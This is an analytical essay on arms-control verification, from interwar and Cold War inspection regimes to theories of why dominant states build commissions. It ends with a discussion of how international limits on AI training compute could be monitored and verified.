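American pressure does not always succeed. Mohamed ElBaradei, who as head of the IAEA had contradicted the American case for war in Iraq, wanted a third term in 2005. The United States opposed him at first but could not find enough support on the board, and eventually joined the others in reappointing him. Two years after the invasion, few governments wanted to punish him for having been right.

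### Neighbours at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union supervised each other without any international body. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A joint commission dealt with disputes, but neither side could outvote the other.

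For thirteen years about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. They checked the vehicles leaving the gate to make sure none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. The United States wanted access to Soviet factories, so it accepted the kind of foreign inspection that Wilson had ruled out in 1919.

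Each side could enforce its inspection rights by threatening to end the other's, whereas other inspectorates rely on outsiders for enforcement. If the Soviets had shut American inspectors out of Votkinsk, the United States could have shut Soviet inspectors out of the Utah site the same day. This works only while both sides value inspecting each other more than hiding their own activities. The resident inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the INF Treaty in 2019. By then some American officials also disliked a limit that did not apply to China.

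### Ninety-nine ways to check

Researchers at Uppsala University have compiled a database of the verification rules in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, which three teams analysed during a two-day event in April 2026. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) count 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also count 99, but in 33 treaties, and neither page explains the difference.

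The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, or 95 per cent. Multilateral agreements are more varied:

| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An international body | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

A central secretariat is more practical than mutual inspection, which would require 37,056 separate arrangements if each of the OPCW's 193 members inspected all the others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to reject as politically motivated. Bustani's dismissal shows that the secretariat's neutrality also needs protection.

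International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data. If each of the 13 is a separate mechanism, 43 per cent of the mechanisms run by international bodies allow for challenges, compared with 5 per cent of those run by the parties. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. Another possible explanation is that the superpowers needed challenges less because they had satellites. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

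These figures describe how governments designed their treaties, but not whether the designs worked or whom they favoured. A database of this kind includes the chemical convention's challenge inspections whether or not anyone has requested one. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, since a few detailed American-Soviet treaties may account for many of the bilateral ones.

The third team, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), scored each agreement out of 100 for the strength of its verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, they combined six features, such as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic, using weights they chose themselves. The highest scores went to two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (59) and New START (57), followed by the 1987 missile treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (49). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate,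 scored 19. The team attributes the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

Iran's place on that list does not fit their explanation. The 2015 agreement was unequal, because six powers, five of them nuclear-armed, negotiated limits and inspections for Iran alone. Strict verification also seems possible when a coalition is strong enough to demand it from a weaker state. The Control Commission in Germany and UNSCOM in Iraq, whose inspectors could in principle go anywhere, support this view.

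Neither kind of agreement has lasted. The Iran agreement, which the United States left in 2018, is now defunct. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

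## Why a dominant state would create a commission

A dominant state that creates a commission makes some things harder for itself. It needs its partners to agree on the rules, it can lose votes, and inspectors may report something unwelcome. Political scientists offer two broad explanations for why it would create one anyway. Some think it accepts real limits on its power in return for something valuable. Others think the limits are slight and the commission mostly helps the dominant state get what it wants.

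Proof that a government wanted an advantage from an arms control treaty does not rule out that it also accepted real limits, because a government can want both. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. He finds that governments have usually pursued several of them together, and gives the example of the Nixon administration, which combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

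### Giving up some power to keep the rest

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) begins with a state that has just won a major war. It is much more powerful than other countries, but it expects its lead to shrink as they recover. It could use the time to force its will on them, but coercion takes a lot of resources, and weaker states will resist if they fear domination. They also fear that the winner will withdraw and leave them exposed.

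The winner can therefore offer a bargain in which it accepts rules on how it uses its power and gives weaker states a say in decisions, and they accept an international order that suits it. If the rules last, they will still serve the winner after its lead has gone. The weaker states will agree only if they believe the winner will keep its word, and Ikenberry thinks democracies are easier to believe because outsiders can watch and lobby their governments. He compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and finds the fullest version of this bargain in the order the United States built after 1945.

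This arrangement entrenches the winner as well as constraining it, since the winner wants its advantages to outlast its lead. Unlike the more sceptical writers, Ikenberry claims that the other states get a real limit on the winner in exchange. A commission built on such a bargain should give weaker members votes that matter, apply its rules to the winner too, and be hard for the winner to leave.

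The Western European Union fits Ikenberry's theory only in part. West Germany sat on the Council that supervised its arms, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent. But Britain kept inspectors out of its home territory, and the United States, by far the strongest Western power, never joined the Union. It committed itself to Europe through NATO instead, so the theory explains the wider settlement better than it explains the arms commission.

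### Approval that can be refused

In *Channels of Power* (2009), his book on American policy towards Iraq, Alexander Thompson asks the narrower question of why a state strong enough to act alone would ask permission from a body it does not fully control. He argues that other countries cannot easily judge a powerful state's intentions. If it accepts the delay and restrictions of working through the UN Security Council, foreign leaders have some evidence that its aims are limited. Foreign publics, who follow the details less closely, can judge the plan by the Council's verdict, because the Council's members have different interests and are unlikely to approve a plan that serves only one of them.

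The Council's approval can reassure other governments only if the Council can also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that another government thinks the strong state's aims are equally likely to be limited or aggressive. If the Council approves 80 per cent of limited plans and 20 per cent of aggressive ones, its approval raises the estimated chance that the aims are limited from 50 to 80 per cent. If the Council approves everything, the estimate stays at 50 per cent and the strong state gains nothing by asking. To gain this credibility, the strong state must accept that the Council will refuse one in five of its plans even when its aims are limited.

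On this theory, a strong state should want a commission whose members disagree with one another and whose staff it does not choose. As Thompson would expect, the United States fought with much less foreign support in 2003, after the Council's refusal, than in 1991. The hidden antennas in the Iraq commission's relay stations are harder to explain. A government that valued the inspectors' independence because it brought trust took a large risk by spying through them. It may have expected nobody to find out, in which case it needed the commission only to look independent.

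### Taking away the old choice

Weaker states usually join institutions voluntarily, but Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that they can still end up worse off than before the institution existed. Suppose a country values the present situation at 10, and a group of stronger states then sets up an institution that works well enough without it. The country's position falls to 4 if it stays outside and to 6 if it joins, so it chooses to join.

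Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". It does not require threats, but the strong states must gain from going ahead even if nobody follows, because otherwise the others could stop them by refusing to join. His main cases are economic. He argues that Mexico's leaders would have preferred no free trade agreement between the United States and Canada. Once those two had signed one in 1988, Mexico was better off joining a larger agreement than staying out.

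The closest match among the arms commissions is France in 1954. Many French politicians wanted no German army. But the United States and Britain were determined to rearm West Germany in some form, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the plan for a European army failed. After it failed, France could no longer keep Germany disarmed. By the end of the year it had accepted a German army, along with bans on producing certain weapons, British troops on the continent and an inspection agency.

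France, one of the supervisors, could no longer keep the old arrangement, while the state whose arms were limited regained an army. The agency was part of what France received for giving way. Under Gruber's theory, one would therefore look for clauses that make a reluctant member's position bearable, and ask what that member had before anyone proposed the institution.

### Equal votes and informal control

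Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Union run on two sets of rules. The formal rules give weaker members a share of control, without which they would have little reason to take part. The informal rules let the leading state override normal procedure when it cares a great deal about the outcome. Weaker members tolerate this because the leading state does not interfere often and the institution is worth much more with that state in it. Stone finds, for instance, that the United States has obtained easier loan conditions from the Monetary Fund for countries important to it.

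A commission could give every country an equal vote and still rely on one of them for money, experts and satellite pictures. At the chemical weapons organisation, for example, the United States has one vote like every other member, but in 2002 it secured the removal of the director-general, José Bustani, while his dealings with Iraq were hindering it. Three years later, it failed to stop Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

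ElBaradei may have mattered less to Washington by then, which would make its defeat consistent with Stone's theory. But Stone's defenders could explain any defeat this way, so a researcher testing the theory would have to establish how much the leading state cared about a decision before knowing who won.

### Rivals who police everyone else

Two dominant states backed the nuclear inspectorate, even though they were enemies. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines two older views of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one that it was a bargain most countries found worthwhile and the other that it was a cartel the superpowers imposed. In their game-theoretic model, each state chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do.

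Most states in the model prefer to go without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do the same. A few want them regardless and must be coerced. The superpowers can do this only because the rest comply willingly. They must also cooperate, since a superpower that disciplined its own allies while its rival armed new ones would be worse off. The two authors call this collusion because the superpowers agreed in private, sometimes disguised their agreement, and put the burden on other states.

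They explain the timing by arguing that, until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain friends have the bomb. France and China then acquired it and became much more difficult allies. They also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it, and found support for the model's predictions.

Leopoldo Nuti, the historian who studied Italy's peace treaty, was not convinced. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), he argued that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States had forced both sides to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow had always worried most about West Germany. He cited a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. In line with this, the Soviet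 Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. Hal Brands, another reviewer, pointed out that Jimmy Carter's defence secretary had spoken just as frankly of setting aside American objections to Pakistan's programme "for the time being".

These exceptions suggest a cartel that enforced its rules when it was convenient. They are consistent with the model, in which collusion requires both superpowers to think it worthwhile, but they show that inspection alone could not produce collusion. Julia Macdonald asked in the same reviews whether China would one day share the Soviet interest in colluding with the United States. In September 2026, China and Russia both voted against the atomic agency board's decision to report Iran to the Security Council.

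### When inspection itself is the danger

A weaker state may refuse inspectors even if it means to obey the limits. Two rivals could save the money spent on an arms race by agreeing to the balance of power it would produce, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because thorough enough inspection would expose any cheating. The problem is that inspectors also see such things as the layout of a base, the quality of permitted weapons or the routines of a leader's bodyguards.

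An arms control agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it can rule out every agreement. Suppose the limited state gains 20 if it cheats successfully and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. It no longer benefits from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent, because the expected gain (0.6 × 20) then equals the expected loss (0.4 × 30).

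The inspecting state values the agreement at 50 and an attack without inspections at 20. But inspections also reveal something about the limited state's defences, so each percentage point of detection makes an attack worth one point more. At 40 per cent detection, an attack is worth 60, which is more than the agreement. The limited state can foresee this, so it can safely allow at most 30 per cent, which is too little to deter cheating.

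| Situation | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point of inspection adds 1 to the value of an attack | 40% | 30% | No |
| Better instruments halve what inspectors give away | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Satellites already provide 20 points of detection | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Satellites already provide 40 points of detection | 40% | No inspectors needed | Yes |

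In the last two rows, the inspecting state has its satellite pictures with or without an agreement, so the original value of 20 already includes them. Only what inspectors learn beyond those pictures makes an attack more attractive.

In the full model, the two states bargain repeatedly, and the "attack" may be sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

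The naval treaties between the world wars match the bottom row of the table. The British Admiralty saw no need to inspect warships, because nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. That reasoning did not apply to armies and aircraft, but Britain still opposed inspection of its own forces, partly because its stocks had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspection would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

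The missile treaty of 1987 belongs in the second row. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) gives more weight to political changes like this one, and argues that new leadership or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

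Civilian uses complicate the trade-off further. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, and that each visit exposes more when the technology is built into many other activities. The prospects for arms control are worst when both conditions hold.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most ambitious case. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, they report that almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved a sensitive place, such as Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and concealed weapons work. At the time, the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. In recordings captured after the invasion, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction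 as proof that he had weapons.

This explains the late 1990s well, but it explains 1991 less well, when Iraqi guards at Abu Ghraib were hiding equipment for enriching uranium. Coe and Vaynman also go too far when they say that there would have been no war without the trade-off. They assume in their model that the inspecting state wants only to stop the other from arming. American officials had said for years that they also wanted a different government in Baghdad, which harmless inspections would not have given them.

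The limited state may refuse any inspection that would let the dominant state spy on it. A dominant state that mainly wants compliance therefore has a selfish reason to create a third-party commission that tells it only whether the limited state is complying. A victor with an army nearby can force its inspectors in, as happened in Germany and Iraq, but the limited state still fears spying and later obstructs them by locking gates or failing to provide escorts.

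### Does peace last longer?

Statistical studies of how long peace lasts after a war give some indication of what commissions add. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997, following each until fighting resumed or the observations stopped. She estimated the *hazard*, the risk that war resumes at a given moment if it hasn't already, with a Weibull model, which lets this risk rise or fall over time. Her controls included whether the war ended in a stalemate, how deadly it was, whether the enemies were neighbours, and how their relative strength changed afterwards.

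The results in *Scraps of Paper?* include several that bear on commissions:

- *Joint commissions*, on which both former enemies sat to settle disputes, went with an estimated hazard that rounds to zero. An estimate like that usually means the data contain no failures while such a body was operating.
- *Arms control* had no reliable effect. The estimate was a 57 per cent higher hazard, but it was far from statistically significant and changed direction in other versions of the model.
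- *Full demilitarised zones* cut the hazard by about 90 per cent.
- *Settlements imposed by a victor*, of which there were eight, never broke down within the period. One did soon afterwards, when India and Pakistan fought again in 1999.

The joint commissions seated both former enemies, whereas Germany had no seat on the Control Commission. Their success is an argument for including the limited state, but not a strong one, because enemies who agree to sit together may already want peace. Fortna notes that a government's willingness to work in the Arab-Israeli armistice commissions could signal its intentions. Continued outside mediation was associated with a six times higher hazard of renewed war, and the most likely reason is that mediators stay where peace is already fragile.

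The imposed settlements also provide little evidence about imposed arms limits. Fortna counted a settlement as imposed when the victor decided the issue they had fought over. Britain did this in the Falklands but placed no limits on Argentina's forces. Of the victors' commissions, only the one in Iraq falls within her period, and she classed the Gulf War as ending in agreement because Iraq formally gave up its claim to Kuwait. Her data end before the American invasion of 2003.

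Peace tends to last after a decisive victory. In Fortna's main models, the hazard of renewed war was between 9 and 44 times as high after a stalemate as after a clear win. Lasting peace under a victors' commission is therefore not enough to show that the commission helped preserve it.

Fortna studied whether war resumed, and an agreement can limit weapons without affecting whether it does. A Leiden University thesis covers conventional arms control (CAC) agreements between adversaries since the First World War. Its third part, *The Impermanence of CAC Agreement Success and Failure*, concludes that these agreements have been more successful than critics imply.

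Suzanne Werner was less hopeful about agreements in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999). She applied hazard analysis to wars between states from 1816 to 1992 and compared three reasons why peace might fail: the war had not settled the original dispute, nobody enforced the terms, or one side had grown strong enough to want better terms. The third had the clearest effect. In most of Fortna's models, too, a change in relative strength significantly raised the hazard of renewed war. In 2005 Werner and Amy Yuen reported that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the combatants to accept them, even if the agreements were strong.

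If Werner is right, a victor has a good reason to want a commission, because it can slow the recovery that would lead the loser to challenge the terms. Her result also implies that the loser will press to change the terms once it recovers, whatever they are. This fits Germany in the 1930s, although Hitler's aims mattered as well as German strength.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

The theories imply different ways a dominant state would design a commission, and each would be weakened by certain facts.

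| Theory | Design the dominant state should accept | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ikenberry: mutual binding | Rules that apply to itself, and real votes for weaker members | It abandons the rules as soon as they cost it something important |
| Thompson: credible approval | Members and staff who can refuse it | Other governments react in the same way to approval and refusal |
| Gruber: removing the old choice | Concessions that make joining bearable | Reluctant members could have kept their old position, or preferred the new one |
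| Stone: informal control | Equal votes, with reliance on its money and experts | It loses on a matter it had already treated as vital |
| Coe and Vaynman: collusion | Inspection of everyone except the colluding powers | The rivals regularly protect their own clients from punishment |

Much of what happens in a commission fits all five explanations. A strong state that loses a vote on travel expenses may be honouring a bargain, building credibility or saving its influence for a more important issue. Distinguishing between the explanations requires cases in which the state badly wanted a result and the commission's rules stood in the way. Even then, its public statements are poor evidence, because a government using a commission for its own ends will describe it in the same terms as one that has accepted real limits. Private records from before the decision are better, especially if they show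 which designs the government rejected and why.

French papers on the voting change of 1923 might contain such evidence. If ministers gave up majority voting to keep British officers in Berlin, France accepted a real limit to keep its partner involved, much as Ikenberry would expect. If they expected Foch's committee and the French chairmen to continue directing the inspections regardless of the voting rule, Stone's theory would explain the concession better.

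## Limits on AI computing power and how they would be checked

Some researchers now propose an AI inspectorate that would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as earlier inspectors counted rifles, missiles and uranium. A developer trains an AI model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The total number of operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, which researchers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally produced more capable models. It is an imperfect guide to capability, but a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably tell what the model will be able to do.

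Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (a 3 followed by 24 zeros), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do 990 trillion operations a second, so a single one would need about 96 years. Developers therefore run thousands of chips together for weeks or months.

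Only a few companies can make such chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory these processors need. Large data centres are also hard to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night and need cooling equipment that satellites can see.

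### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt its development, possibly for decades. It contains three main limits on computing:

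- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

The 16-chip limit is meant to make the ban hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s can do 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so they need 63 million seconds, almost exactly two years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, but Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years by assuming that the chips are busy only half the time and use less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

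The same calculation for larger clusters shows why size matters so much. The last column draws on assessments by Scher and colleagues and by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Usually, unless someone hides it |
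| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Rarely |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Hardly ever |

Other proposals set the ban much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name a figure: one sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Under a limit of 10²⁷, DeepSeek-V3's developers could have used over 300 times as much computing power as they did. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more out of the same computing power.

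The European Union already places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that EU regulators rely on figures reported by the companies and have no independent technical means of checking them.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Under MIRI's draft, each member would have 120 days to list its clusters above the 16-chip limit and bring them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The list would be a baseline declaration, and the other members would have to find out what it omitted.

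Inspectors would start with a better count than the Control Commission ever had in Germany. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has identified where just 15 per cent of the chips are, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work on sales records would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China, since MIRI estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled there.

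Satellites help only with the larger sites. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also little help in finding small clusters, because perhaps a thousand data centres exceed 10 megawatts, but millions of businesses use as much power as a hundred chips. To find small clusters, a government would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and its own police, and foreign inspectors would have to trust that it had actually searched.

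The draft's appendix sets earlier deadlines for registering larger clusters. Authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100 and the smallest in the second year, in each case slightly before a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴. This schedule is sensible, but it contradicts the 120 days in the treaty text.

A state that deliberately hides chips is a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and even a site with 10,000 could break the ban in 28 hours. But they rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find more.

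### Following new chips

If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search only once for chips hidden before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because there are so few factories, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice before a chip moves. It also treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which would rule out the excuse German and Iraqi officials gave for weapons that had disappeared without records.

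A chip's response time could also help to show where it is. The chip answers signals from several computers at known locations, and because no signal travels faster than light, each delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and that computer. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. But a well-resourced state could probably make today's chips report a false location, according to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods.

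All of this depends on chip-making staying concentrated among a few producers. China is building its own supply chain, and Ansari worries that this concentration could weaken before engineers finish the more sophisticated checks that rely on it.

### What are the chips doing?

Inspecting a known data centre requires no new technology. MIRI's staff think governments could begin almost at once, with inspectors counting chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. Finding out what kind of work the chips are doing (*chip-use verification*) is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users (*inference*), and the draft would ban only training.

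Inspectors could require operators to log what their chips do, then repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. Ansari reports that software has recognised training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to deceive it. Training involves far more traffic between chips than inference does, so slower cables would make large training runs impractical while leaving most inference unaffected.

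Ansari rated 20 methods by how close they are to use. Inspections, power monitoring and export controls are available now. The methods an international treaty needs most still require more research: tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and remote off-switches. Until those methods exist, MIRI would keep inspectors in the data centres and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the one method sure to work at a known site, but it would also stop the permitted uses that the treaty is supposed to protect.

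Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, though many of the answers are still only proposals. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 12 days, so the paper's conclusions do not cover the smaller projects that MIRI wants to ban.

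### Interviews and whistleblowers

The three methods that rely on people need little new technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview such people and track where they work. If several of them suddenly moved to an obscure military institute, that would be worth investigating even if satellites had detected nothing.

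Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The Control Commission went further and paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what they exposed, subject to a maximum reward. At that rate, and without the maximum, someone who exposed 10,000 hidden H100s would earn nearly $8 million at 2025 prices. MIRI considered rewards but left them out of the draft because governments might object to foreigners paying their citizens to betray them.

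Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, but a few trusted researchers can look for more efficient ways to train models without involving any of these workers.

### Who would have to stop?

A cap on training directly limits only developers who could otherwise exceed it, most of whom are in the United States and China. A country whose companies have never come near 10²⁴ operations would not have to stop anything, although its universities might have to move their larger clusters into monitored buildings.

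Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". American companies have been ahead largely because they reach each new level of capability first, and the cap would prevent anyone from reaching a new level. By this argument, the cap would severely constrain the strongest state, more than the Washington Naval Treaty constrained a country that did not much want to build warships.

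A counterargument is that the cap applies to new training and leaves old models in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could keep running them, while a country without such a model could never legally train an equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly favoured states that had tested a bomb before 1967. The naval treaty was stricter in this respect because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships they already had.

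Two things limit the advantage that the draft would protect for the leaders. Owners could not use more than 10²³ operations to improve an old model, so the leaders could not pull much further ahead. And the developers of many older models have published the weights, so the protected advantage is only the gap between the best private models and the best public ones. Other clauses would strengthen the leaders' position. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips, and members would need the consent of the treaty's governing council to obtain chip-making equipment. The United States and China would at first be the only countries on that council.

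Whether a cap would constrain the United States or entrench its lead depends on what would have happened without one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A cap would deprive the United States of a growing advantage if that gap was going to widen, but if the gap was going to close, the cap could preserve for decades an advantage that would otherwise have lasted for months.

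Delay strengthens the second argument, because each new generation of models adds to what the leaders keep. MIRI's draft also assumes, as MIRI judged in August 2025, that existing models cannot do much dangerous research themselves. A year later, many of the people building these models were worried about AI that automates AI development. A cap on training alone would now leave such models with their owners, and checking what a model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave it as a reason not to wait.

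### Where the comparison with weapons weakens

Unlike battleships, AI chips have civilian uses, such as answering customers' questions and searching for new medicines. Companies own most of them, so inspectors would have to work inside ordinary businesses. Armies and intelligence agencies also have clusters above the 16-chip limit, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The draft allows less intrusive checks at these sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that members might find this unfair. The weakest checks would also be at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

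The amount of computing that inspectors have to control also keeps shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the computing needed for a given level of capability falling to a third each year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. If the trend in computing continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and 16 H100s could train it in 81 days instead of two years. After a little over four years, training it would take fewer than 10²² operations, and the draft requires no monitoring below that level.

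Governments could lower the limits every year, but the limits would soon cover clusters that nobody can find, and eventually home computers. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research into more efficient training. This ban would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since such research can require little more than a few people and common equipment. Developers can also spread training over many distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest projects.

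Inspection could also give away more than it did in the past. An American inspector at Votkinsk might learn something about a Soviet missile but could not leave with it, whereas anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the model. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off is therefore unusually sharp for AI. Under MIRI's draft, a developer who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show inspectors all the code and data, and give them copies of the model on request.

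### Proof without disclosure

Hardware might ease this problem by confirming that a developer has followed the rules without showing anyone the model. In one design Ansari describes, a small second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors everything going in and out. It counts the operations and issues a signed record of the total, which inspectors can read without seeing the code, data or weights. If anyone opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys so that they can't be used to sign false records.

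In another approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a few intervals and repeat the training from one copy to the next. If their results match the saved copies, the developer's account of the training is probably true. Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the training, and these would have to keep the copies secret. Researchers have not yet shown that the method is both efficient and secure.

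In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such devices would let inspectors detect more cheating for each secret they learn, as the sensor at the Votkinsk gate did for missiles. But they are some way off. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips have them. MIRI hopes that adding devices to existing chips would take only one or two years once inspectors know where the chips are. The security features in current chips mainly protect data centre customers from one another, and would not stop a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart.

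The inspected state would also have to trust whoever made the device. After the reports of hidden antennas in Iraq, China would have reason to fear eavesdropping through monitoring equipment inside American-designed chips. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine any device that reads the traffic between chips. They are also wary of devices that can punish as well as observe, such as remote off-switches, and suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on checking research bans, acknowledges that someone could use verification tools to do harm.

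### How much checking is enough?

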